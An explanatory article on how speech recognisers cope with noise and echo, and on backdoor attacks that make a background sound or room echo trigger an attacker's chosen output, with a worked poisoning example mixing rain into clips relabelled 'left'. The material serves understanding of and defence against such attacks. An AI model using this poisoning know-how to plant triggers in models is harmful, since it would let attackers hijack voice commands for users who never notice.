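# Noise-robust speech recognition and hidden triggers in background sound

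## What are noise robustness and hidden triggers?

A speech recogniser turns speech into text or into one of a fixed set of commands. Microphones rarely pick up speech alone, so developers train recognisers to give the right words even when rain, traffic, machinery or room echo covers part of the speech. Noise robustness is how well a recogniser keeps its accuracy in such conditions. A backdoor is a rule hidden in a trained model that makes it give an output chosen by an attacker when a certain trigger is present, and behave normally otherwise. In speech recognition, the trigger can be a background sound or the echo of a particular room.

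Background sound is a serious problem for speech recognition even without an attacker. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, put the word error rate of good recent systems at roughly 1.4% for clean audiobook recordings and 25.5% for dinner parties recorded by distant microphones in people's homes. Noise and echo explain only part of the gap, because dinner guests also talk faster and less clearly than people reading aloud.

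### From sound wave to output

When someone says "stop" to a device, the microphone picks up the changes in air pressure and the device measures them, typically 16,000 times a second, so a one-second command becomes a list of 16,000 numbers. Software then cuts the list into short overlapping frames. *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction*, a companion chapter of the same textbook, says that each frame usually lasts 25 milliseconds and starts 10 milliseconds after the one before, which makes about a hundred frames per second. The sound is roughly steady within each frame, so a Fourier transform can measure its energy at each frequency. The results are placed side by side to form a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other.

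Most recognisers compress this picture before using it. Human hearing separates low pitches more finely than high ones, and the mel scale copies that with the formula mel(f) = 1127 · ln(1 + f/700), where f is the frequency in hertz. The step from 100 to 200 Hz covers about 133 mels, but the step from 4,000 to 4,100 Hz covers only about 24. A bank of filters spaced along this scale adds up the energy in each band, and taking the logarithm makes the result less sensitive to the speaker's distance from the microphone. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenAI's Whisper recogniser, which used 80 such bands. With that many bands, the word "stop" becomes a grid of about 80 by 100 numbers.

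At this point, the voice is still mixed with the rest of the sound. The hiss of a boiling kettle, for example, fills cells in the same grid as the voice. Any separation of speech from background happens later, inside the model, which learns how to do it from its training examples.

The acoustic model maps these features to probabilities of speech units or pieces of text. In older recognisers, engineers trained it separately from a pronunciation dictionary and from a language model, which estimated how likely a sequence of words was (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*, 2025). Today's end-to-end systems merge all three into one network. In Whisper, an encoder turns the grid into an internal representation, and a decoder writes the transcript one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using both the audio and the text so far. Some current systems,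 such as the one described in *Hy ASR 3.0 Technical Report* (2026), build the recogniser on a large language model.

Command classifiers are much simpler. *Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018) describes a public dataset of 105,829 clips, each a second long or less, in which 2,618 people say single words. In the standard test, a model sorts clips into twelve classes: ten command words such as "yes", "left" and "stop", one class for any other word, and one for silence. The "silence" clips contain background noise, some of it recorded near running water or machinery. The model scores each class and chooses the one with the highest score. Such models are small because they have to run all the time on a phone or other battery-powered device.

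To make a command classifier output "go" instead of "stop", an attacker only has to change which of twelve options it picks. Making a free transcriber produce a chosen sentence is a different problem, because the attacker has to control a series of tokens, each of which depends on those before it. An attack that works on the classifier may well fail on the transcriber, and the only way to find out is to test it there.

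### Echo, noise and the measurement of errors

Between the mouth and the microphone, the room changes the sound. The usual model of this is

received = h * x + n

where x is the speech, n is the added noise, and h is the room impulse response, the pattern of echoes between the speaker and the microphone. The star stands for convolution: every instant of the speech sets off its own copy of the echo pattern, and the copies add up. Take a room with a single echo, half as strong as the direct sound and 50 milliseconds late. At 16,000 measurements a second the delay is 800 samples, so the received value at time t is x(t) + 0.5 · x(t − 800), plus the noise. Real rooms have thousands of echoes. *Far-Field Automatic Speech Recognition* (2020) divides them into early reflections, which help both listeners and recognisers, and late reverberation, which smears the sounds into each other and costs a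 good deal of accuracy.

The formula is a simplification. *MB-RIRs* (2025), which presents a set of simulated room echoes, points out that it can add echo to the speech but not the noise, as if the two came from different rooms. The paper also tested an alternative that applies the same echo to both, which gave similar results. An attacker can put a trigger in either n, as a background sound, or h, as the echo of a room.

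How loud the noise is relative to the speech is the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

signal-to-noise ratio = 10 · log10(speech power / noise power)

Power here is the average of the squared sample values. At 0 dB, speech and noise have equal power. At 10 dB the speech has ten times the power of the noise, and at −5 dB the noise has about three times the power of the speech. Researchers who mix noise into clean recordings scale the noise to reach a chosen ratio. If a rain recording has the same power as the speech and the target is 10 dB, they multiply the rain samples by 0.32, the square root of one tenth. The same ratio can express how loud a background trigger is relative to the speech.

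Accuracy is enough to score a command classifier, but free transcription needs a different measure because the output can have too many or too few words. Word error rate is the smallest number of word substitutions, deletions and insertions that separate the output from the correct transcript, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If the speaker says "please turn off the kitchen lights" and the recogniser writes "turn of the kitchen lights now", it has dropped "please", replaced "off" with "of" and added "now". That is three errors over six words, or 50%. Because insertions count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

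The measure penalises harmless differences of style, and Radford and colleagues found that standardising the text first cut the measured rate by up to half on several datasets. It also ignores meaning. Writing "turn on the alarm" for "turn off the alarm" counts as one error in four words, the same as a mistake in "the". *Mega-ASR* (2026) describes a recording from a distant microphone on which one leading recogniser, Qwen3-ASR, returned nothing and scored 100%, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro returned fluent text unrelated to what the speaker had said and got a better score, 86.1%. This is a single clip, chosen by the makers of a competing system to showcase their own, but the flaw comes from how the score is calculated and would appear with any similar clip. Ignoring meaning matters a great deal for security, because an attacker usually wants one particular wrong word rather than a high error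 count.

### What a backdoor is

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the backdoor attack its standard form in *BadNets*, using images. They trained a US street sign classifier that identified ordinary stop signs correctly but classified a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. Its accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point.

The method needs no special algorithm. Training always adjusts a model F to reduce its errors on labelled examples, and the attacker only changes what the examples are. For a clean recording x with correct label y, training pushes towards F(x) = y. For a poisoned recording, which is x with the trigger added, it pushes towards F(x + trigger) = t, where t is the label the attacker wants. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Devil in the Room*, write the attacker's aim as a sum of three terms to make small: the error on poisoned examples,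 the error on clean examples, and the difference between a poisoned recording and its original, so that people do not notice the change. (When the trigger is an echo, "adding" it means convolving the speech with it.)

The model learns to react to the trigger, even when the voice in the recording is saying something else, because the trigger is what the poisoned examples have in common. Their speakers differ, and often their words do too, so reacting to the trigger is the easiest way to give the answer the attacker has marked as correct for all of them. Gu and colleagues compare the result to two networks side by side, one doing the normal job and the other detecting the trigger and overriding the first. The attacker usually cannot add a second network, so poisoned training puts both jobs into the weights of one.

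Researchers describe such an attack with three numbers. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered; at 1%, an attacker on Speech Commands would alter about 1,060 clips. Some papers calculate this rate slightly differently. *SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2024) adds the poisoned clips to the clean set and divides their number by the clean set's original size, so its 10% is about 9% of the enlarged set. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's output. A fair test leaves out inputs whose correct label is already t, because they could count as successes even if the trigger had no effect. Benign accuracy is the backdoored model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and it is meaningful only when compared with the accuracy of a clean model of the same design.

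A normal test score is the benign accuracy, because the test recordings do not contain the trigger and the attacker trained the model to be correct on such recordings. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, a customer keeps a private set of test examples and rejects any model that falls below a target accuracy, but the backdoored model still passes. Testing in noise does not reveal the backdoor either, unless the tester happens to include the trigger. A recogniser could score well in a hundred kinds of background noise and still have a backdoor triggered by another kind.

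### Three things that sound alike

Ordinary noise, adversarial examples and backdoor triggers can all reach the microphone as unexpected sound and cause a wrong output. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker alters at the time of use to cause an error in a model whose training nobody tampered with.

| | Ordinary noise | Adversarial example | Backdoor trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes it | Nobody in particular: weather, traffic, the room | An attacker | An attacker |
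| When | During use | During use | In two steps: before or during training, then during use |
| Access needed | None | The input, plus the model or the ability to query it | The training data, the training process or the model file; later, some way for the trigger to occur |
| Typical result | Scattered errors | An error the attacker worked out for an honest model | The output the attacker trained in |

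Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs in a model nobody has tampered with, whereas a backdoor is something the attacker puts there. To make an adversarial example, the attacker has to search for a sound that happens to fool the model, but an attacker planting a backdoor can pick a convenient sound first and then train the model to react to it. This is why an everyday sound can be a trigger. The same recording of rain may be harmless noise to one recogniser and a trigger to another, and nobody can tell which by listening to it.

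Setting off a backdoor may take little effort. In Chen and colleagues' attack, the attacker walks into the target room and speaks normally, and the room's echo acts as the trigger. Xin and Lv mention earlier work in which ambient noise alone sets off the backdoor, so an ordinary user may activate it unknowingly.

### Where an attacker gets in

Planting the rule is the harder part, and there are three main ways to do it.

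*Public datasets.* Warden gathered most of Speech Commands from volunteers through an open web page, then paid crowd workers to type the word they heard in each clip, one worker per clip, and removed clips where the typed word did not match the label. That check would catch a crudely poisoned clip, such as a recording of "yes" labeled "stop", but not an altered copy of the dataset that someone republishes later. Free transcription uses far more data and looser checks. Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on 680,000 hours (about 78 years) of audio with transcripts from the internet. They filtered out machine-made and badly aligned transcripts, but these filters only target poor quality, which a careful attacker can avoid.

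In outsourced training, a company that lacks the computing power to train a model sends its data and model design to a provider and gets trained weights back. Gu and colleagues let the attacker do anything during this process, including adding examples, changing the training settings, or editing the weights by hand.

Many developers download a model that someone else has trained and adapt it to their own task, but adapting it does not reliably remove a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US sign classifier on Swedish signs, its accuracy still dropped by an average of 25% on images containing the trigger.

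Insiders can use any of these routes, and Chen and colleagues count the provider and its employees among the possible attackers. Their own attack assumes the least about the attacker, who can alter training data but knows nothing about the model. However, *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks* (2023) cautions that lack of access to training data makes backdoor attacks considerably harder in practice. Laboratory success rates measure how often an attack works once the attacker has gained the necessary access, not how often attackers gain it.

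An ideally robust recogniser would return the same words for h * x + n whatever the room and whatever the noise. A background trigger works only if one particular h or n changes the output. Developers get much of their robustness from noise-augmented training, in which the model learns from speech mixed with many backgrounds, always paired with the correct transcript, and so learns to ignore the background. This might make a recogniser harder to backdoor, because the model has to react to the trigger for it to work. But it might also make backdooring easier, because a model trained on thousands of backgrounds may have learned to tell them apart, and one exception among thousands may be easy to learn.

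## How are speech recognisers made to work in noise?

Developers can clean the sound before it reaches the recogniser, or train the recogniser on noisy sound. Cleaning made sense when recognisers learned from clean recordings and did badly on anything else. Today's large recognisers get most of their noise robustness from training, and in several recent tests, cleaning the sound first made their transcripts worse.

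### Normalising the features

The cheapest method is a little arithmetic on the features. Many older recognisers use cepstral coefficients, which come from applying a cosine transform to the log energies of the mel bands in each frame. Cepstral mean and variance normalisation takes each coefficient c, works out its mean μ and standard deviation σ over the whole recording, and replaces its value in frame t with

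c′(t) = (c(t) − μ) / σ

Subtracting the mean removes anything that multiplies the spectrum by the same factor in every frame, such as a cheap microphone that halves the energy above 4,000 Hz. Halving the energy subtracts a constant from its logarithm, the cosine transform turns that constant into another constant, and subtracting the mean removes it. Dividing by the standard deviation, σ, then restores some of the contrast between loud and quiet frames, which noise reduces.

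Normalisation helps with differences between microphones, but it cannot deal with a noisy room. Added noise, unlike a fixed multiplier, changes the logarithms of loud and faint sounds by different amounts. Suppose the noise has an energy of 10 in some band. A loud vowel with an energy of 1,000 in that band rises to 1,010, so its natural logarithm rises by 0.01. A faint consonant with an energy of 10 rises to 20, so its logarithm rises by 0.69. No single subtraction can undo both changes. Room echo causes a different problem. It lasts for hundreds of milliseconds, while a frame lasts 25, so each frame contains echoes of many earlier ones.

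### Cleaning the sound before recognition

Speech enhancement with one microphone often works by masking. Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025), in *When De-noising Hurts*, describe the steps in MetricGAN+, a widely used denoiser:

1. A Fourier transform gives the spectrogram X(t, f) of the noisy audio, for frame t and frequency f.
2. A neural network takes the magnitude of each cell, |X(t, f)|, and outputs a mask M(t, f), which is a multiplier for that cell.
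3. Multiplying the two shrinks the cells that the network attributes to noise.
4. An inverse transform turns the result back into audio, using the phase of the noisy original.

Masking assumes that each cell contains mostly voice or mostly noise. Where the two overlap, turning down the noise also turns down the speech. *Where Speech Enhancement Hurts Recognition* (2026) lists two common explanations for why enhancement can harm recognition: the enhancer adds artifacts, and it removes faint speech cues that the recogniser needs. The paper also describes a simple remedy, mixing some of the noisy original back into the enhanced audio.

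Chondhekar and colleagues tested the denoiser MetricGAN+ on 500 mock medical consultations with four recognisers, including Whisper and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used the original recordings and nine versions with added noise. Denoising increased the error in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition. With hospital background noise at 10 dB, Whisper's word error rate (after some standardising of units and numbers) rose from 8.8% on the noisy audio to 25.8% on the denoised audio. Denoising the original recordings raised the error by 1.3 to 3.2 percentage points.

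Fela and Mowlaee (2026), in *Perceptually Better, Semantically Worse*, also tested how denoising affects a language model's interpretation of the transcript. They passed 2,974 recordings of requests to a voice assistant through Whisper and had a language model sort each transcript into one of 77 intents, such as booking transport. Noise at 10 dB raised Whisper's word error rate from 50.7% to 53.1%, and denoising with MetricGAN+ raised it further to 64.7%. The language model chose a different intent than it had for the clean recording in 13.5% of cases with noise and 31.8% after denoising. In one case "Book me a train ticket" became "We're free to go." Denoising still improved the standard quality score, PESQ, from 1.76 to 1.94. Whisper did so badly on the clean recordings that the absolute error rates mean little, but the direction of the change agrees with the medical study.

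Both studies tested the same denoiser, which was trained to raise PESQ, a formula that predicts how good speech sounds to people, so the studies' results may not apply to enhancers with other goals. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) found the same pattern with another system, SAM-Audio, which improved the signal quality of noisy Bengali and English speech but made Whisper less accurate. *Navigating Speech Enhancement for Real-Time MRI* (2026) reports mixed results for people speaking inside a loud scanner. One enhancer, RE-USE, lowered the word error rate in 11 of 15 comparisons, and by an average of 1.3 points across all 15. Another, PASE, lowered it in five and raised it in nine. Both were compared with audio that had already gone through a simpler noise filter. Because sound quality is a poor guide, it seems that a developer can only find out whether an enhancer helps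 by testing it with the recogniser in question.

Cleaning works better when it uses information the recogniser lacks. Fela and Mowlaee also simulated a call in which the device's loudspeaker was at least as loud as the user. Whisper transcribed the loudspeaker instead of the user, and its word error rate reached 144.8%. An echo canceller, which receives a copy of the loudspeaker signal and can subtract it, reduced the rate to 70.0%.

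### More microphones, or a camera

An array of microphones adds information about direction. Sound travels at about 343 metres per second, so if one microphone is 10 centimetres further from the speaker than another, the voice reaches it 0.29 milliseconds later, or nearly five samples at 16,000 samples a second. The simplest array method, delay-and-sum beamforming, shifts the M signals so that the voice lines up, then averages them:

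output(t) = (1/M) · Σ x_m(t + d_m)

where x_m is the signal at microphone m and d_m is its delay. The voice adds up in step. If the noise at each microphone is independent of the noise at the others, averaging cuts its power to 1/M, so four microphones improve the signal-to-noise ratio by 6 dB and eight improve it by 9 dB. Real noise is less obliging. A low rumble is almost identical at closely spaced microphones, so averaging barely reduces it, and a television directly behind the speaker comes from the same direction as the voice. The method also needs good estimates of the delays, which echo makes harder to get.

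Microphone arrays are still among the best options for distant speech. *Oído* (2026), which presents a recogniser for a five-dollar chip, concludes that an array would help more at a distance than a different recogniser. *MMW* (2025), a system for smart glasses, builds on earlier multi-microphone versions of Whisper that were significantly more accurate in noise and with several people talking. But most recognisers cannot use the extra channels directly. All 24 systems that *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026) evaluated on distant speech accept only one channel, so the array has to combine its signals first.

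A camera can record lip movements, which acoustic noise does not affect. Buitrago and Hernando (2026), in *Bootstrapping Audiovisual Speech Recognition in Zero-AV-Resource Scenarios*, built a Catalan recogniser that uses lip movements, although no Catalan video with transcripts was available for training. They used software to animate still photographs of faces so that the lips matched 723 hours of transcribed speech. On 52 minutes of real television footage, the model had a word error rate of 19.6%, against 23.1% for the same design trained on audio alone. A version that used only the video had an error rate of 105%, so lip movements help only when combined with audio.

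As Buitrago and Hernando added white noise, their model lost accuracy more slowly than Whisper-large-v3, which was slightly better without noise (18.3%). This comparison cannot isolate the effect of the video, because the two systems also differ in size, design and training data. Testing the audio-only version of their model at the same noise levels would have been more informative. Lip video also requires a camera with a clear view of the mouth, which rules it out for most smart speakers and phone calls.

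### Training on noisy copies

Noise-augmented training needs no extra equipment and adds no processing when someone uses the recogniser. The developer starts with clean recordings and their transcripts and makes noisy versions as follows:

1. Take a clean recording x with its transcript y.
2. Draw a noise clip n at random from a library and cut it to the same length.
3. Draw a target signal-to-noise ratio r, in decibels, from a chosen range.
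4. Measure the level (the square root of the power) of the speech and of the noise, and compute g = (speech level / noise level) × 10^(−r/20).
5. Train on x + g·n, with y as the correct answer.

Patel, Behera and Sharma (2026), in *NOPE-HYPE*, derive the formula for g by starting from the definition of the ratio, r = 20 · log10(speech level / (g × noise level)), and solving for g. The factor is 20 because power is the square of level.

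If the speech has a level of 0.1, the noise has a level of 0.05, and the target signal-to-noise ratio is 10 dB, the noise is scaled by g = (0.1 / 0.05) × 10^(−0.5) = 2 × 0.316, or about 0.63. The scaled noise has a level of 0.0316, which is 3.16 times lower than the speech. Squaring 3.16 gives a power ratio of 10, which equals 10 dB. For a target of −5 dB, g would be about 3.56, and the noise would be louder than the speech.

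If half of a recording is silence, its average power is half that of the speech, so noise scaled to that average comes out 3 dB quieter than intended. Saini and colleagues avoid this in their test recordings by measuring the speech and noise levels only where the person is speaking.

Room echo needs a few more steps:

1. Take a clean recording x with its transcript y.
2. Draw a room and a position for the speaker, with the matching room impulse response h.
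3. Convolve x with h.
4. Draw a noise clip and convolve it with the response from its own position in the same room.
5. Measure the levels again, compute g from the new values, add the noise, and keep y.

As a small example of the convolution, suppose the speech is three samples, 0.2, 0.4 and −0.1, and h is 1, 0, 0.5, which is the direct sound followed two samples later by an echo half as strong. The output is 0.2, 0.4, 0, 0.2 and −0.05. The third sample is zero because the echo of the first cancelled it, and the recording has grown from three samples to five. Echo also changes the speech level, so step 5 measures it again. If the room raises that level from 0.1 to 0.12 and the noise is still at 0.05, a 10 dB target now requires a g of about 0.76.

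Impulse responses can be measured or simulated. Saini and colleagues compared the two for one office in three states, from bare brick to absorbent panels, and the word error rates differed by only 1.7 points on average. This suggests that developers can use simulation to cover far more rooms than they could visit, although the comparison was limited to one office.

Each time a recording comes up in training, the developer can draw a new room, noise and ratio. The whole procedure amounts to finding the model settings θ that minimise an average:

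minimise over θ: average over (x, y), h, n, r of L( F_θ(h * x + g·n), y )

L is the loss, for example the negative log probability that the model assigns to the correct transcript. Training cannot cover every combination, so it estimates the average from the draws. The formula rewards correct words whether the network discards the background or keeps track of it internally.

A related method, SpecAugment, alters the spectrogram instead of adding noise. Tabrej and colleagues explain that it blanks out random blocks of time and of frequency and slightly stretches or squeezes the timing, so the model learns to fill gaps from context. The method is very common and takes little compute.

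### Commands in unfamiliar conditions

An average over sampled noises depends on which noises are sampled. Baranger and Maison (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise*, tested this on Speech Commands, with 40 models of different designs and sizes for each kind of training. Their training noises were ten long recordings of vehicles and motors and nine of explosions and gunshots, mixed in at between −5 and 25 dB. They tested the models at 5 dB with the training noises, with other noises of the same kinds, and with MUSAN, a public library of music, speech and noise. They also used clips from two other collections, with new speakers and no added noise. Some of their models took features from HuBERT, a large speech model pre-trained on unlabelled audio, instead of a spectrogram.

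| Error rate of the best model (%) | Spectrogram, clean training | Spectrogram, noisy training | HuBERT features, noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean commands | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Noises used in training | 13.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| New noises of the same kinds | 15.0 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| MUSAN noises | 12.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| New speakers, Texas Instruments digits | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| New speakers, Common Voice | 2.8 | 5.4 | 2.0 |

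Training with noise at least halved the best models' errors on every noisy test, including tests with noises from a library not used in training. It also nearly doubled their errors on Common Voice, which has speakers the models had not heard before. Using HuBERT features removed this problem.

Baranger and Maison add up the average changes in clean and noisy accuracy across all 40 models. Training on both groups of noises gained 16 percentage points when the test used those same noises, but only one point when it used MUSAN. SpecAugment gained five points on the first test and three on MUSAN. Baranger and Maison warn that testing on the training noises overstates robustness.

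### Choosing which noises to train on

If the sample matters this much, developers need a way to choose it. *NOPE-HYPE* offers one for the case in which they have many noisy environments and cannot afford to tune their training for each. Patel and colleagues start with 12 environments from a public collection of recordings, including a café, a bus, an office and a laundry room. They describe each by its average energy at every frequency and define the distance between two environments as one minus the correlation of these curves. (They also use a second measure based on absolute differences.) Then they look for the set P of k environments that makes the following as small as possible:

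max over environments e of ( min over p in P of distance(e, p) )

They choose the set so that even the worst-covered environment is similar to one in the set. There are only 220 ways to choose three of the 12 environments, so a computer can try them all. The best set is café, laundry room and car. The largest distance from any environment to the nearest one in the set is 0.077 with one environment, 0.032 with three and 0.028 with four, so a fourth adds little.

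For each chosen environment, a simulator generates noise with the same average spectrum as that environment, along with slow changes in loudness, sudden clicks and some background chatter. Patel and colleagues tried nine simulator settings in each of three environments, or 27 training runs for each language pair. Their task was translating English speech into Hindi or German text, which is harder than transcription and gives much higher error rates.

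Before this search, Patel and colleagues had compared types of training noise with 50 hours of speech from English to Hindi. Whisper's word error rate was 57.2% after clean training. Adding plain white noise raised it to 62.7%, while realistic noise lowered it slightly, to 55.6% with real recordings of all 12 environments and 55.5% with simulated noise. In separate tests on a second model, SeamlessM4T, including background chatter in the training noise lowered the error on noisy speech from 46.4% to 45.0%. Simulated room echo raised it from 45.9% to 48.0%, which they attribute to a mismatch between the echo in training and in testing.

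The comparison between simulated and real noise is useful. The case for the selection step is weaker because Patel and colleagues report no comparison with three environments picked at random. Their distance measure also compares environments by spectrum, which may not reflect how similarly they affect a recogniser.

### Pulling clean and noisy speech together

Noise-augmented training corrects the model based only on its output. Another approach is to make the model's internal representation of noisy speech resemble its representation of the same speech without noise.

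HuBERT, a natural model to try this on, learns without transcripts. Training hides stretches of a recording, and the network predicts which cluster of similar sounds each hidden frame belongs to. Researchers call this self-supervised training because the labels come from the audio itself. A developer then trains the model further on a smaller amount of transcribed speech. The original HuBERT learned mostly from clean audiobooks, so it handles noise poorly. Its word error rate is 3.4% on test-clean, the easier of the two test sets in the audiobook collection LibriSpeech, but rises to 60.7% with a babble of voices at 0 dB.

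Ahn, Jang and Kim (2025), in *HuBERT-VIC*, start with two copies of the pre-trained model. The "teacher" stays fixed and processes clean recordings, while the "student" processes the same recordings with added noise and keeps learning. From the last layer of each, they take the same 512 frames at random, each described by 768 numbers. Call these z_i for the teacher and z′_i for the student. The training loss is

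total = HuBERT loss + 5·s + v + c

- The invariance term s is the average of ‖z_i − z′_i‖², the squared distance between the clean and noisy versions of a frame. It pulls the two together.
- The variance term v is the average over the 768 dimensions of max(0, 1 − √(variance + 0.0001)). It penalises any dimension of the student's output whose standard deviation falls below about 1, so that the student cannot give nearly the same output for everything.
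- The covariance term c is the sum of the squared covariances between different dimensions, divided by 768. It discourages dimensions from duplicating each other.

Ahn and colleagues report that their method lowers the average word error rate in noise from 7.3% to 5.6% on test-clean and from 17.4% to 15.1% on test-other, the harder set. These are relative reductions of 23.3% and 13.2%. The noise was babble, music or natural sounds at 0, 5, 10 and 15 dB, and the baseline was a HuBERT that had continued its pre-training on noisy speech without the three new terms. The gains over HuBERT-AGG, an earlier method that also learns from a clean teacher, are smaller, at 11% on test-clean and 2% on test-other.

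The training noise came from the same three categories of the MUSAN library as the test noise, at 5 to 10 dB. The results therefore cover somewhat louder and quieter noise than in training, but no new kind of noise. On clean speech, the new model matched the original HuBERT's error rate of 3.4%, while the noisy baseline's rose to 4.3%.

Most of the gain comes from the invariance term. In a smaller experiment on test-clean, adding it cut the error in noise from 5.4% to 4.4%, and the other two terms together brought it to 4.2%. The variance term could be expected to add little, because it is there to prevent collapse, where every input gets the same representation, and a student trained to match a fixed teacher's varied outputs cannot collapse without increasing the invariance term, s.

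Wagner and Zusag (2026), in *Noise-Robust Forced Alignment for Spontaneous Speech*, found that a simpler version of the idea also works on a type of noise it was not fitted to. Their system finds when each word in a known transcript starts and ends, so they measured timing errors rather than wrong words. At 0 dB of white noise, the average error was 273 milliseconds with cepstral features and 136 with features from WavLM, another self-supervised model. They then fitted a projection of the WavLM features to pairs of clean and noisy recordings, choosing directions that separate speech sounds but are little affected by the noise. This reduced the error to 96 milliseconds, although the only noise in the pairs was music.

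### Very large and varied training data

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet recordings that already contain traffic, music, echoes and the effects of bad microphones, so developers don't have to simulate them. According to Buitrago and Hernando, the later Whisper-large-v3 was trained on a million hours of such audio plus four million hours with machine-made transcripts. Training still minimises average error, but the frequency of each kind of noise now depends on what people put on the internet, and nobody knows exactly what the recordings contain.

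A recogniser's robustness depends on its size as well as its training data. Goswami (2026), in *Whisper-RIR-Mega*, added measured room echo to 1,600 LibriSpeech recordings and found that it raised the word error rate by 2.3 points for Whisper-large-v3 and 15.5 points for the smallest Whisper. Saini and colleagues found that compressed recognisers matched the others on clean speech but performed worst in loud noise. Shrinking a model to fit on a phone may therefore make it less robust without changing its results on clean speech.

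Some developers now combine large pre-trained models with heavy simulation. *Mega-ASR* took Qwen3-ASR, already one of the most robust recognisers available, and trained it further on 2.4 million simulated clips. It combined seven basic effects, including noise, distance, echo and dropouts in transmission, into 54 plausible scenarios, such as distant speech with echo in a church. Training moved from easier to harder clips and left out any with a word error rate above 70%, because those made training unstable. The average word error rate across three noisy benchmarks fell from 7.9% to 6.7%.

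Again there was a trade-off, as the error on the clean LibriSpeech test rose slightly, from 1.62% to 1.78%, and the developers say that other abilities, such as recognising special keywords, also suffered. To fix this, they added a small classifier that judges whether a recording is degraded and sends it to either the new weights or the original ones. With the classifier, the clean error was 1.63%, and almost all of the improvement on noisy speech remained.

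### How accurate are recognisers in noise in 2026?

Haq, Rudovic and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Accent Gap*, tested a range of current recognisers on spoken questions about personal finances from 90 people, most of them with British accents. They simulated each condition from the same clean recordings. The average word error rate was 6.0% on clean speech, 9.8% with room echo, 11.8% with noise, 12.9% over a simulated telephone line, 20.0% with overlapping talkers and 28.6% in the "environment" condition. This last condition combines damage from devices and audio compression with a quieter voice, so it does not measure background sound.

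The figure for overlapping talkers is striking because the competing voices were always at least 5 dB quieter than the speaker, while the noise was up to 5 dB louder. *Oído* shows that the type of sound matters a lot even at the same loudness. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 5 dB, car noise worsened its small recogniser's results by less than 0.3 points, kitchen and living-room noise by one to two points, and a cafeteria with people talking by 4.7 to 6.0 points. Other voices interfere more because they consist of the sounds that the model has learned to transcribe.

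Saini and colleagues recorded new speech for their benchmark and keep the test audio private, so no recogniser can have trained on it. These are the word error rates of the 15 leading systems:

| Condition | Mean (%) | Best system (%) | Worst system (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the microphone, no noise | 4.4 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| In a room, 14 dB or more | 10.1 | 6.7 | 15.1 |
| In a room, 8 to 12 dB | 20.5 | 13.9 | 29.5 |
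| In a room, −2 to 6 dB | 41.3 | 28.4 | 57.0 |

Most of the 15 people who read the sentences were not native speakers of English, but the same voices are used in every condition, so accent cannot explain the increase. The systems' error rates barely differ on clean speech but spread across almost 30 points in loud noise. The smallest Whisper model, which was not among the leading 15, had an error rate of 137%, mostly because it transcribed stretches of pure noise as sentences.

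The *Mega-ASR* comparison, from May 2026, shows a similar drop in accuracy on NOIZEUS, a set of sentences mixed with noise. In moderate noise (15 dB), Whisper-large-v3 had a word error rate of 2.2%, Google's Gemini 3 Flash 8.5% and OpenAI's GPT-4o transcription model 2.6%. When the noise was as loud as the voice (0 dB), their rates rose to 34.7%, 55.8% and 62.4% respectively. The paper's own model, also called Mega-ASR, had a rate of 19.8% at 0 dB.

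### Average noise and chosen noise

All these numbers are averages over sampled noises, and so is the training objective. A noise therefore affects training only in proportion to how often it comes up. If a developer samples 10,000 noise clips equally often and the finished model fails every time on one of them, the average error rises by at most 0.01 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice.

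Protection against an adversary would require a different objective, in which the average over noises becomes a maximum:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of ( max over n in S of L( F_θ(x + n), y ) )

Here S is the set of all sounds the adversary could play. None of the methods above solves this problem. *NOPE-HYPE* minimises a worst case, but only the worst-case distance between the spectra of the 12 environments on its list. Noise-robust training can make a recogniser accurate on noises like those in its sample, but it gives no guarantee about a particular sound that an adversary has chosen.

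## How does a background sound become a trigger?

A background sound becomes a trigger when it appears with one label so consistently in the training data that the model treats it as the best evidence for that label. Suppose a command classifier learns ten words from 22,000 clips, about 2,200 for each word. An attacker takes 100 clips of each word, mixes the same recording of rain into them and labels all 1,000 "left". About 2,100 clips of "yes" are still labeled "yes", but 100 are now labeled "left". The rain is therefore more reliable evidence than the spoken word, because every clip that contains it is labeled "left".

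### Why the model takes the shortcut

The last layer of a typical classifier adds up evidence. It gives each label k a score

s_k = Σ_j w_kj · f_j

where f_j is how strongly feature j is present in the clip and w_kj is how much that feature counts towards label k. The probability of a label is e^(s_k) divided by the sum of the same expression over all labels. For each training clip, the training procedure adjusts every weight a little:

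change in w_kj = η · (y_k − p_k) · f_j

Here p_k is the probability the model gave label k, y_k is 1 for the label marked as correct and 0 for the others, and η is a small step size.

If a feature is 1 when the rain is present and 0 when it is not, every rainy clip raises its weight for "left" and lowers its weight for the other nine words. Clips without rain don't change these weights, because the feature is 0. The evidence from the spoken word is less consistent. For a feature that detects the sound of "yes", 2,100 clips raise its weight for "yes" and 100 lower it.

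Suppose "yes" normally scores 5 points more than "left" when someone says "yes", giving odds of e^5, or about 148 to 1, for "yes". If training makes the sound of rain add 10 points to the score for "left", the same word spoken in the rain gives odds of 148 to 1 for "left". Without the rain, the answer is still "yes", which is why benign accuracy hardly changes. A real network also has to learn features in its earlier layers, but one recording of rain is an easier pattern to learn than a word spoken by hundreds of people.

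Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. A model could learn the same rule without an attacker if all the "left" clips in its training data happened to come from one rainy afternoon.

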